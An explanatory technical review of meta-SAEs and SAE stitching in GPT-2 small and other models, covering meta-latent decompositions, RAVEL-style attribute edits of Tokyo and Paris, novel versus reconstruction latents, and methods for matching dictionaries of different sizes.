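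The six meta-latents in the Einstein decomposition have activation values of 0.31 (science and scientists), 0.30, 0.25, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19 (words starting with a capital E). The squares of these values add up to only 0.37. They would add up to 1 if the six directions were at right angles and rebuilt the Einstein direction exactly. Unlike the toy compounds, the Einstein direction probably contains much that these meta-latents leave out.

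One can also work out an implied activation for a meta-latent on text. Replacing each $d_i$ in the base SAE's reconstruction with $\hat{d}_i$ gives meta-latent $j$ the total coefficient

$$\sum_{i} f_i(x)\,a_j(d_i)$$

on input $x$. The base SAE has about 42 active latents on an average token. With four meta-latents each, the rewritten sum could have up to about 170 terms, or fewer where latents share parts. The smaller dictionary therefore comes at the price of a less sparse description of each token, as the comparison of simple and compound dictionaries would suggest.

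### Cost

Training a meta-SAE takes little compute or storage once the base SAE exists. The GPT-2 decoder directions take up about 150 megabytes at standard precision, while storing the activation vectors for 300 million tokens would take more than 900 gigabytes. Training a new SAE with 2,304 latents would require those activations, and therefore running GPT-2 on the text. The meta-SAE processed between a third and a ninth as many vectors, depending on which account of its training is right, and didn't use the language model. The saving grows if a researcher wants dictionaries at several levels of detail, because all of them can use the same small training set.

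Much of the software is public too. The BatchTopK paper by Bussmann and colleagues links to its training code, and Levinson released code for training a base SAE and a meta-SAE together.

Training a meta-SAE has no compute advantage for anyone who already has a small SAE trained on the same activations. They could use regression to approximate each latent of the larger SAE as a sparse sum of parts, with the small SAE's decoder directions as the parts, without training a second dictionary. According to the original post, this would plausibly give similar results. A reply in the post's comments adds that BatchTopK has the mild advantage of making the average number of parts easier to control.

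## Do the components mean anything?

A meta-SAE returns a few components for any decoder direction, whether or not those components correspond to anything in the language model. Researchers have inspected the components, scored them and used them to change what GPT-2 predicts. Changing predictions could provide the strongest evidence that the components are meaningful, but that experiment was the smallest.

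### Reading the decompositions

*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* gives this decomposition of the Einstein latent:

| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, locations and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

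Five of the labels fit Einstein himself, and one fits the spelling of his name. A spelling component is expected, because the base latent fires on the word "Einstein" as well as representing the person. The physics label is a little off, since Einstein is known for relativity and quantum mechanics rather than electricity. The original post points out that those subjects are rarer in text. A meta-latent has to be useful for many base latents (85 on average), so a rare subject may not get its own and is replaced by the nearest common one.

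The latent for rugby has components for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and "activities or processes". The latent for the Android operating system has components for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The last probably reflects the location of Google, which develops Android.

These lists are easy to make sense of afterwards but would have been hard to predict. A reader would have accepted Wales or New Zealand as readily as Ireland, since all three are rugby nations. Whether a list seems plausible is therefore a weak test of whether the components mean anything.

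The latent for "parted", as in "parted ways" or "parted company", has less obvious components:

- words for ending or stopping (0.35)
- adverbial phrases such as "square off" and "iron out" (0.27)
- words for a part, portion or piece (0.27)
- crossings and boundaries (0.23)
- collaborations (0.18)

Together, the components cover the meaning of the phrase (the end of a collaboration), its grammar and the word "part" inside "parted". The researchers suspect that the component for crossings helps the model predict "ways", because it is associated with words like "path" and "road". Components can thus relate to the next word as well as to the text the latent responds to.

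The original post describes the list with rugby and Android as "slightly cherry-picked". Even that list includes a latent for democratic principles and social equality with much vaguer components, such as "themes of personal development" and "conjunctions of phrases related to emotions". The "parted" latent is better evidence because it comes from a comparison of randomly selected latents. But in the other random example, a latent for phrases like "sheet of" and "wall of", three of the five components are for overlapping kinds of phrases with "of", and one, "user prompts with 'to'", has no clear connection to the latent.

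The post also lists the same activation values for these two latents, in the same order (0.35, 0.27, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.18). A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence, so the values for at least one latent may be wrong, and both sets need checking.

The researchers couldn't find a clear meaning for some meta-latents, including the most frequent one, which is active on 2% of the base latents (about 980). They suggest that it might be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents don't explain. They don't report what share of the 2,304 meta-latents they could interpret, but anyone can browse the full set on their public dashboard.

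### How much of each latent the components cover

Leask and colleagues report 55.47% of variance explained. If the average decoder direction is close to zero and the reconstructions are the best possible fits, this corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees between a typical latent and its reconstruction, or a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

This could not happen by chance. Given 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions, the four that best match a particular vector would account for only about 5% of its squared length. The decoder directions must therefore share a lot of structure.

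Variance explained is calculated from the vectors alone, so it doesn't measure whether this structure is meaningful. A meta-latent that averages a group of near-duplicates can raise the figure as much as one that represents "German". Bussmann and colleagues later interpreted variance explained more cautiously, as a proxy for the information that latents share. The figure is also an average over 49,152 latents, so the meta-SAE could reconstruct some of them almost perfectly and others barely at all.

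The Einstein latent may be one of the less well-covered ones. Its squared activations add up to about 0.37, so if the meta-latents were at right angles, about 63% of the direction's squared length would be uncovered.

This approximation is sensitive to the angles between the meta-latents. If the six meta-latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.1 with each other, their sum would have a squared length of about 0.55. The best-fit reconstruction would then leave about 45% unexplained, which is close to the average for all latents. The calculation also ignores the fixed vector that the meta-SAE adds to every reconstruction.

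Either way, the meta-latents leave out a large part of the direction, and anything specific to Einstein would have to be in that part. Five of the six labels also fit Johann Encke, a nineteenth-century German astronomer. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues write that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents", but leave open whether the remainder is unique to him or could be decomposed further.

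### Matching descriptions to latents

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the labels carry information about the latents. They gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of all the meta-latents active on one base latent, along with descriptions of that base latent and four others chosen at random. The model had to pick the description that best matched the labels.

On a random sample of 1,000 latents, the model was right 73% of the time, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Guessing would give 20%. If the model recognised the right answer for some latents and guessed on the rest, it recognised about 66% of the latents. Because the sample was random, this result also partly addresses the worry about cherry-picked examples.

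The test is fairly easy, though. Four random latents from a dictionary of 49,152 will usually be about unrelated subjects. If the alternatives were "sheet of", rugby, Android and "parted", the label "science and scientists" would be enough to identify Einstein, even if the other five components were meaningless. A harder version would use similar latents as the alternatives. The base SAE has latents for Edison and for the word "astronomer", each with a cosine similarity of 0.47 to the Einstein latent. Telling Einstein apart from these would require several of the labels to be right.

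The labels also aren't independent of the answers, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them from a set of descriptions that included the description of the base latent being tested. The effect is probably small when a meta-latent is active on 85 base latents, but it could be large when it is active on only a few. Writing the labels without the tested latent's description would remove this problem.

The 27% of wrong answers are hard to interpret too. Some may come from meta-latents with no coherent meaning, while others may come from a poor description of a base latent whose components make sense. One useful comparison would replace a latent's meta-latent labels with the descriptions of its nearest neighbours. If those descriptions worked equally well, the 73% would show that similar directions have similar descriptions, but not that the meta-SAE had found parts.

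### The RAVEL benchmark

Neither the variance explained nor the multiple-choice test shows that GPT-2 uses the components. To find out, researchers have to change a component and see whether the model's predictions change as its label suggests.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard way to do this. The name stands for "Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models". The benchmark covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. The task is to find a part of the model's activations that controls one of these attributes without affecting the others.

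Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a method has found the part that represents a city's continent. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the value of that part. Then they run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", substitute the value from Tokyo, and check whether the prediction changes from "Europe" to "Asia". They also make the same substitution in "People in Paris speak", where the prediction should still be "French".

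The Cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes as intended. The Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. A method that changes the continent 90% of the time but preserves the other attributes only 50% of the time would score 70%. Some test cases use cities or prompts that the method didn't see in training, so memorising a few successful edits doesn't help.

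Huang and colleagues scored about 40% on the language model Llama 2 7B by replacing the whole activation vector. An SAE scored 48.6% on new entities, such as cities, and 46.8% on new prompts. The best method, which learned its directions from examples of the desired changes, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. Country and language were among the hardest attributes to separate, even for the methods trained to do so.

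### Moving parts of Tokyo to Paris

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues used a simplified version of this task in what they call an informal case study. They tested Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, chosen because their names and attributes are all single tokens in GPT-2. The attributes were country, language, continent and currency, though currency isn't in RAVEL. GPT-2 small is poor at producing these facts in text, so they compared the log-probabilities of three candidate answers, such as Japan, France and Egypt.

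A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word. The closer it is to zero, the more likely the word, and a difference of 1 means that one word is about 2.7 times as likely as another.

The base SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. For the cruder edit, the researchers set the Tokyo latent to zero and held the Paris latent at the activation it has on text about Paris, at every token in the prompt.

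For the finer edit, they changed the components of the Tokyo latent. The meta-SAE decomposes the two latents as follows:

| Meta-latent | In Tokyo | In Paris |
|---|---|---|
| City references | yes | yes |
| Names starting with T | yes | no |
| References to Japan | yes | no |
| Endings with an "i" and a later "o" | yes | no |
| "-us" substrings | no | yes |
| French city names and regions | no | yes |
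| Features of words in Romance languages | no | yes |
| Capital cities | no | yes |

The researchers set some of Tokyo's meta-latents to zero, clamped some of the Paris ones to their activations on the Paris latent, and rebuilt the direction from the result. If $K$ is the set of Tokyo meta-latents they kept and $A$ is the set of Paris ones they added, the new direction is

$$d' = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad v = b'_{dec} + \sum_{j \in K} a_j(d_{Tokyo})\,u_j + \sum_{j \in A} a_j(d_{Paris})\,u_j$$

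Dividing by the length of $v$ gives the new direction a length of one. Otherwise, removing components would also tend to weaken the latent's overall effect, making it harder to tell what caused a change in the predictions.

In their main example, they removed the meta-latents for cities, names starting with T and references to Japan, and added the one for Romance languages. These are the log-probabilities for the Tokyo prompts, leaving out the answers for Cairo, which never came first:

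| Answer | Unmodified | Whole latents swapped | Meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −11.15 | −19.30 | −12.29 |
| France | −16.93 | −9.99 | −13.27 |
| Japanese | −9.56 | −14.14 | −12.21 |
| French | −16.40 | −9.86 | −10.87 |
| Asia | −12.41 | −14.61 | −13.14 |
| Europe | −14.85 | −13.31 | −14.38 |
| Yen | −11.20 | −13.24 | −13.27 |
| Euro | −14.97 | −12.35 | −11.50 |

Swapping the whole latents changed all four answers to those for Paris. The finer edit changed the highest-ranked answers for language and currency to French and the euro, but left those for country and continent as Japan and Asia. The researchers take this as evidence that meta-latents allow more precise edits than SAE latents.

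The edit doesn't look like a weaker version of the full swap, which is one point in favour of their interpretation. If the log-probabilities moved in a straight line from the first column to the second, the country would change about 38% of the way along and the currency at about 81%. A partial swap would therefore change the country first, whereas the edit changed the currency but not the country. However, nobody has reported trying the partial swap, and real models may not respond in a straight line.

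### Why the edits are weak evidence

The unchanged answers were less stable than they appear. Japan was originally about 330 times as likely as France, but only 2.7 times as likely after the edit. The log-probability gap between them shrank by 4.8, nearly as much as the 5.5 change in the gap between yen and euro. The country stayed the same partly because Japan started with a larger lead. RAVEL also counts whether the top answer changes, but it does so over thousands of cases, so near misses like this would show up as failures on some cities.

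The probabilities are also extremely small. The highest value in the table, −9.56, corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 14,000. The edit changed the ranking of three answers that GPT-2 was very unlikely to give.

The researchers found their edits by trying all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents. Tokyo has four that they could keep or remove, and Paris has four others that they could add, so there are up to 256 combinations. With this many attempts, some interesting patterns could appear by chance, and the researchers report no results on prompts that they hadn't used in the search. They list four outcomes that differ from the original answers:

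| Removed from Tokyo | Added from Paris | Country | Language | Continent | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | Japan | Japanese | Asia | Euro |
| City, T, Japan | Romance languages | Japan | French | Asia | Euro |
| City, T, Japan | "-us" | France | French | Asia | Euro |
| City, T, Japan | French cities | France | French | Europe | Euro |

The combination in each row changed everything that the one above it changed, plus at least one more attribute. No combination changed only the country or only the language. The search therefore didn't find separate controls for the four attributes.

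Some of the labels fit the results. Adding "French cities and regions" makes the model place Tokyo in France and in Europe. Other results are harder to explain. In the second row, the researchers removed "references to Japan", yet Japan remained the top answer. The only Tokyo component left was the one for endings with an "i" and a later "o", though Tokyo has no "i".

The "-us" component is stranger still, because adding it moves Tokyo to France. The original post suggests that this happens because Paris is the only major capital with this ending, apart from Vilnius and Damascus, but calls the explanation unsatisfactory. "Paris" doesn't end in "-us". The label may be wrong, or the direction may include information about Paris that the label doesn't mention. Either way, someone relying on the label would not have predicted the effect.

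Some of the changes could also come from the reconstruction itself. The new direction is made only from meta-latents and the fixed vector, so it leaves out whatever part of the Tokyo latent the meta-SAE did not capture. The natural control is to rebuild the Tokyo latent from its original four meta-latents and measure the predictions again. The post gives no log-probabilities for this case.

The comparison with SAE latents is also rather unfair to the latents. The researchers swapped one latent for another, although about 42 are active on an average token. Editing a chosen subset of those might also have changed the language without changing the country. They measured only the candidate answers, so they would have missed any damage the edits could have done to unrelated predictions. They acknowledge that they tested few city pairs and that the approach needs further validation. The later conference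 paper by Leask and colleagues doesn't include the experiment.

### Later tests on the same task

A larger test is possible even with GPT-2 small. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether SAEs could separate a city's country from its continent. They used 40 cities with single-token names and put five worked examples in each prompt to help the model answer. For each SAE, they trained a mask to select which latents to replace, so the edits could involve many latents at once.

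The best of the four SAEs scored about 70%, no better than a mask over ordinary neurons. At layer 5, it changed the country correctly 88% of the time but preserved the continent only 53%. A supervised method, which learned its directions from examples of the desired edits, scored about 95% in the first seven layers. GPT-2 small therefore represents the two facts in separable directions, which the SAEs failed to isolate. Meta-latents could do better, but Chaudhary and Geiger didn't test any.

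Their results may also help explain why Japan survived the removal of "references to Japan". The supervised method became less accurate after layer 7, because the model was moving information about the city away from the city's token. The meta-SAE's base SAE reads the activations just before layer 8. By then, other tokens in the prompt may already hold information about Japan that an edit to the Tokyo latent doesn't reach.

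RAVEL has since become a standard test for SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies it and seven other measures to more than 200 SAEs, with most of the analysis on Gemma 2 2B. SAEs with more than 400 active latents did unexpectedly well on RAVEL, although researchers usually prefer between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that stricter sparsity forces several concepts into fewer latents, which makes the concepts harder to edit separately. One would expect this if latents are compounds, but the benchmark's SAEs are ordinary ones trained on model activations, not meta-SAEs.

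Levinson trained meta-SAEs for two larger models, GPT-2 large and Gemma 2 9B, but used them to influence the training of the base SAEs. The evaluation measured how often base latents fire together and how well a language model could describe them, but didn't examine what the meta-latents represent or use them to edit predictions. There appears to be no published RAVEL score for meta-latents on any model, so the Tokyo edits are the main evidence that changing a component has the effect its label suggests.

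## What does moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes show?

The Tokyo experiment changed part of an SAE latent and measured the effect on GPT-2. SAE stitching instead changes which latents an SAE contains and tests how that affects reconstruction. This helps show whether the extra latents in a larger SAE cover things the smaller one missed or are narrower versions of latents it already had.

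### The stitched reconstruction

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so terms from two SAEs can go into the same sum. Let $L_0$ be the set of latents taken from the smaller SAE and $L_1$ the set taken from the larger one. Leask and colleagues define the stitched reconstruction as

$$\hat{x} = \alpha\,b_0 + (1-\alpha)\,b_1 + \sum_{i \in L_0} f_{0,i}(x)\,d_{0,i} + \sum_{j \in L_1} f_{1,j}(x)\,d_{1,j}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|L_0|}{|L_0| + |L_1|}$$

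Each latent keeps its own encoder row, so it fires on the same inputs as before. $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the fixed vectors of the two SAEs, mixed in proportion to the number of latents from each. With 768 latents from one and 657 from the other, $\alpha$ is 0.54. The exact mix hardly matters because the fixed vectors of the GPT-2 SAEs have cosine similarities of at least 0.997 and differ in length by less than 0.1%. Swapping them has a negligible effect on reconstruction.

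The name comes from model stitching, in which researchers splice layers from one neural network into another. That usually requires a transformation between the networks, but SAEs trained at the same point in the same model already share a space. Moving SAEs between language models is harder. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) do it with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

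### When an extra latent helps

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error that the smaller SAE leaves on some input, and let $v = f\,d$ be what the inserted latent adds, with activation value $f$ and a decoder direction $d$ of length one. Ignoring the tiny change in the fixed vector, the new error is $e - v$, and the squared error changes by

$$\lVert e - v\rVert^2 - \lVert e\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,e \cdot v = f^2 - 2f\,(e \cdot d)$$

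This is negative only if $e \cdot d$ is greater than $f/2$, which means that more than half of what the latent adds must have been missing from the reconstruction.

Suppose the latent adds $(2, 0)$. If the smaller SAE missed all of this part of the activation, then $e = (2, 0)$ and the squared error falls by 4, to zero. If the smaller SAE had already reconstructed it, then $e = (0, 0)$ and the squared error rises by 4, because the stitched SAE now includes the same contribution twice. If the smaller SAE had reconstructed half of it, then $e = (1, 0)$ and the squared error stays at 1.

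If a latent lowers the average error in this way, that is evidence that it carries information the smaller SAE lacks. Leask and colleagues call these novel latents. They call the rest reconstruction latents, because these re-express information the smaller SAE already has.

The test can be wrong about individual latents. The L1 penalty shrinks activation values, so an SAE can leave some error along the directions of its own latents. Adding a near-copy of an existing latent might then reduce that error without representing anything new.

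Testing latents one at a time takes little compute, since a single pass over the text is enough to average $f^2 - 2f\,(e \cdot d)$ for every latent. Testing all combinations is infeasible, and the effect of inserting several latents isn't generally the sum of their individual effects. If two inserted latents contribute $v_1$ and $v_2$ on the same input, the change in squared error includes an extra term, $2\,v_1 \cdot v_2$. Two latents with similar directions can therefore each reduce the error when inserted alone but overshoot when inserted together.

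### The cosine shortcut

To avoid searching through combinations, Leask and colleagues sort the larger SAE's latents by their decoder directions. For each one, they find its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. They treat latent $j$ as novel if

$$\max_i \frac{d_{1,j} \cdot d_{0,i}}{\lVert d_{1,j}\rVert\,\lVert d_{0,i}\rVert} < \theta$$

and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. For GPT-2, they set $\theta$ to 0.7. Bussmann and Leask call this choice "somewhat arbitrary", but it is roughly where most latents switch from lowering the error to raising it.

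A short calculation suggests why the switch happens there. Suppose the smaller SAE can represent a new latent's contribution only through its nearest direction $u$, which has a cosine similarity of $c$ to $d$. The best it can do is $fc\,u$, which leaves an error of $f(d - c\,u)$. Inserting the latent then changes the squared error by

$$f^2 - 2f^2(1 - c^2) = f^2(2c^2 - 1)$$

which is zero when $c = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

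Two latents from the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents show the extremes of similarity to latents in the 768-latent SAE. One fires on the word "with" and has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to a latent in the smaller SAE that does the same. The other fires on "make sure", and its closest counterparts fire on "suggest" and "note" (0.35), "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and "protect" and "security" (0.30).

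The smaller SAE does seem to be missing something on "make sure". Where the larger SAE's latent is inactive, the squared error is 2.70 for the smaller SAE and 2.23 for the larger one, a gap of 0.48. Where it is active, both errors rise, but the smaller SAE's rises more, to 3.29 against 2.52, and the gap grows to 0.77. Bussmann and Leask found the same pattern on average across all latents they classed as novel.

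They also inserted each of the 1,536 latents into the smaller SAE separately:

| Effect on squared error | Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | Reconstruction (above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 628 | 281 |
| Higher | 29 | 598 |

The threshold correctly predicts whether inserting a latent will raise or lower the error for 80% of latents, compared with 59% for always guessing "lower". About 96% of the latents it labels novel lower the error, but so do 32% of those it labels as reconstruction latents. The "novel" label is therefore fairly reliable, and much more so than the "reconstruction" label.

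These figures look somewhat better than they should, because Bussmann and Leask chose the threshold after seeing how the same latents behaved. The threshold also doesn't necessarily apply to other models. Leask and colleagues found that the switch happens at about 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs.

The calculation above can't explain such a low value. At the break-even point, the smaller SAE must already capture half of what the latent adds, but a single direction with a cosine similarity of 0.4 can capture only 16%. Other latents would have to capture the rest, so the smaller Gemma SAE may often use several latents to approximate one from the larger SAE. Training could also matter, since the Gemma Scope SAEs don't use an L1 penalty and so should leave less error along their own directions for a near-copy to correct.

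### Swapping groups of latents

Most reconstruction latents raise the error when added to the smaller SAE, but they can replace the latents they resemble. To decide which latents to swap, Leask and colleagues draw a graph that links a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger SAE if their cosine similarity is above the threshold. Each connected group is a single swap, in which the group's latents from the larger SAE replace those from the smaller one.

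Days of the week show why whole groups of latents have to move together. In a reply under the original post, the researchers reported that a single weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE splits into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent SAE. The weekday direction is close to the average of the individual day directions. Replacing it with the Monday latent alone would leave the other days with no latent, so all the day latents have to replace it at once.

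The threshold also limits how specific a counterpart can be. A narrower latent might combine the general latent's direction with a specific direction perpendicular to it. Its cosine similarity to the general latent stays above 0.7 only if the specific part is less than about 1.02 times as long as the general part. A very specific version of a broad latent would therefore count as novel.

Most individual swaps raise the error slightly, but almost all lower L0. One would expect this if the larger SAE covers the same information with narrower latents.

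### From one size to the next

The experiments used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small:

| Dictionary size | L0 | Squared error | Fall from previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

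Adding the 657 novel latents from the second SAE to the first cuts the error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18% lower than the first SAE's, so the novel latents provide about half of the improvement.

Leask and colleagues then turned each SAE into the next larger one, in four transitions from 768 latents up to 12,288. Each transition had two stages. They first added the novel latents one by one, which raised L0, and then swapped the groups of reconstruction latents, which lowered it. Both stages lowered the error on average.

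The second stage seems to conflict with the finding that most swaps raise the error. The results may differ because a reconstruction latent swapped into the original small SAE is without the other latents it was trained with, whereas by the second stage the novel ones have already been added.

Bussmann and Leask also built a hybrid with 1,425 latents by adding the 657 novel latents to the original 768. This raises L0 from 35.2 to 53.1, so the novel latents account for about 18 active latents per token. Swapping the original 768 latents for the larger SAE's 879 reconstruction latents then lowers L0 to 39.5. The reconstruction latents account for about 22 of these, compared with 35 for the latents they replace. They therefore represent roughly the same information with about 40% fewer active latents, though the novel latents may now represent some of it.

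The researchers repeated the method on Pythia-410M and Gemma 2 2B. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop paper by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), includes Pythia-410M, with SAEs of 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Bussmann and Leask had already reported similar results for these SAEs. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents from layer 12. With the threshold at 0.4, they could again move smoothly from one size to the other. The pattern therefore isn't specific to GPT-2, but each of these checks covers only one layer and one doubling of dictionary size.

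### An SAE made only of novel latents

If novel latents add information and reconstruction latents mostly reduce L0, novel latents alone should be enough to build an efficient SAE. Bussmann and Leask tried to build one, which they called Frankenstein's SAE. They started with the 768-latent SAE and went through the larger ones in order of size. From each, they added every latent whose cosine similarity to every latent already collected was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens.

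With 40,214 latents, the stitched SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But it activated far more latents per token (a higher L0). A stitched version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with about 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. A commenter pointed out that error and L0 need to be considered together, because any SAE can lower its error by activating more latents. Bussmann and Leask agreed that stitching might not improve the trade-off between the two. They argued that the stitched latents should be as easy to interpret as the originals, since their encoders hadn't changed.

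The decoder had to be retrained because performance began to degrade when the hybrid included novel latents from dictionaries of too many sizes. Latents with a cosine similarity just under 0.7 still share much of their direction, so their sum overshoots, as the extra term $2\,v_1 \cdot v_2$ predicts.

### How much of a larger dictionary is new?

In the introduction to their post, Bussmann and Leask put the share of novel latents at about 35%, which would explain a rounded figure of one third. But for the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents, they count 657 novel latents in the larger one, or 43%. They don't say which pair of SAEs the 35% refers to, so it may describe other sizes or an average over several. For the two smallest SAEs, 43% is the better figure because the counts are available.

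Other ways of counting give higher shares of new latents. If "new" means that inserting the latent lowers the error, the total is 909 latents, or 59%. Another way is to count how the larger SAE uses its 768 extra latents. It has 879 reconstruction latents, only 111 more than the smaller SAE's 768. By this measure, about 86% of the added capacity went to novel latents and 14% to finer versions of old ones. Feature splitting can therefore be common while using little of the added capacity.

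Some latents would count as novel even if the dictionary hadn't grown. Between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents match, which leaves 6% novel. In the larger SAE, 43% are novel, so most of that novelty seems to come from its size. The comparison may be less clear for other designs, since Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 42% of latents matched between two TopK SAEs trained from different random seeds.

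### Are small dictionaries incomplete?

Leask and colleagues conclude from the novel latents that smaller SAEs are incomplete. Part of the smaller SAEs' reconstruction error comes from missing some information entirely, in addition to describing other information coarsely. This matters to anyone using an SAE to look for a particular concept, because an SAE with no latent for "make sure" offers no direct way to study how the model represents it, however interpretable its other latents are.

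Stitching can show that one SAE lacks something another has, but it can't show that the larger one is complete. The error in the GPT-2 series is still falling at 98,304 latents. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) also finds that each doubling of dictionary size raises the best variance explained by roughly two to three percentage points. But larger dictionaries needed about twice as many distinct activations to reach their plateau, so some of what an SAE misses may result from too little varied training data. All eight GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the same 300 million tokens, whatever their size.

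A larger dictionary can also have worse feature absorption, which leaves gaps in what general latents cover. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The larger ones generally reconstructed better and had more interpretable latents, but absorption got worse in every design except Matryoshka SAEs, where it changed little. Inserting latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one would not reveal this problem, because it tests only what the smaller SAE lacks.

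A canonical set could exist even if a dictionary of one size is incomplete. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposes that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover progressively more of them, starting with the most common. On that account, novel latents are features that were too rare for the smaller dictionary to include. If so, many latents should persist as the dictionary grows. In SAEs trained on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, about 70% of the latents at a size of 4,096 had matches at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

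The same theory predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough, if the sparsity is right. This happened in some of the hierarchies tested, which covered word prefixes, geography and species. For all three, recovery at every level was best at the two largest dictionary sizes. These results weaken the case that each dictionary size gives a different but equally good description of the model. However, they come from embedding models, and the theory does not yet explain the 30% of latents without persistent matches.

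### Better ways to match dictionaries

The nearest-neighbour rule lets latents share a counterpart and ignores how often or how strongly they fire. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. They give each latent a share of its dictionary's total weight based on its average squared activation. The method then divides each latent's share among its counterparts in the other dictionary, none of which can receive more than its own share.

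This describes splits more naturally than a yes-or-no threshold, because if a weekday latent divides cleanly into separate days, the method assigns part of it to each day. Matches can also be uneven. In one pair of SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for words like "mom" and "dad" sent 99% of its share to a counterpart, but this made up only 55% of the counterpart's share.

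Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions but never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but always fire together. Direction and activation agreed well for close matches in GPT-2, so such mismatches may not affect many of the labels there, but their possibility is a reason to check activations before treating two latents as the same. The transport experiments compared only SAEs of equal size, so they did not test the method on dictionaries of different sizes.

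### Latents with more than one parent

Leask and colleagues found that some reconstruction latents in the larger SAE have several parents in the smaller one, meaning they link to two or more of its latents in the swap graph. If larger SAEs only split old latents and added new ones, every reconstruction latent would have a single parent.

A new latent can have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to both parents for two reasons. If the parents have similar directions, the new latent may lie between them. If the parents are at a right angle, they account for at least $0.7^2 + 0.7^2 = 98\%$ of the new latent's squared length, so it must be very nearly a sum of the two. The blue-square latent would meet the threshold, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square", but a latent with three equal parts at right angles would not meet it for any of them.

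Such a sum uses one fewer active latent without adding information, as in the coloured-shape example. Leask and colleagues took latents with several parents as a sign that larger SAEs were combining simpler latents as well as splitting broad ones. They trained meta-SAEs to look for the components directly.

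## Are meta-latents the same as the latents of a smaller dictionary?

If a large SAE's latents combine those of a smaller one, a meta-SAE trained on the large SAE should recover the smaller SAE's latents, even though the meta-SAE processes no text. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by comparing their 2,304 meta-latents with the 3,072 latents of an ordinary SAE trained directly on the model's activations.

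### Close matches and swapped directions

Many meta-latents have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to some latent in the ordinary SAE. Chance can't explain this, because the best match among 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically be about 0.13. Neither account of the work gives a percentage for "many", so the overlap is hard to compare with the 94% of latents that match between two ordinary SAEs of equal size.

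*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* reports that the same meta-latents often have no match above 0.7 in the 49,152-latent SAE whose directions they decompose. This is some evidence against the earlier worry that a meta-SAE might copy base latents instead of dividing them, because a copy would have a near-perfect match in the base SAE.

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues also tested whether ordinary latents could replace the meta-latents. They swapped each meta-latent's direction for the most similar one from four ordinary SAEs with 768 to 6,144 latents each, then retrained the encoder for 5,000 passes through the data to suit the new directions. The modified meta-SAE was only slightly worse than the original at reconstructing the base latents. From a similar replacement test, Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of larger SAEs are composed of latents from smaller ones.

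Two details of the test favour the replacements. The four SAEs contain 11,520 directions, five times as many as the meta-SAE, so each replacement is the best of a large selection. The original meta-SAE had only about 667 passes of training, according to the post, so the extra training may have hidden some of the harm done by the replacement. Giving the original encoder the same extra training would make the comparison fairer.

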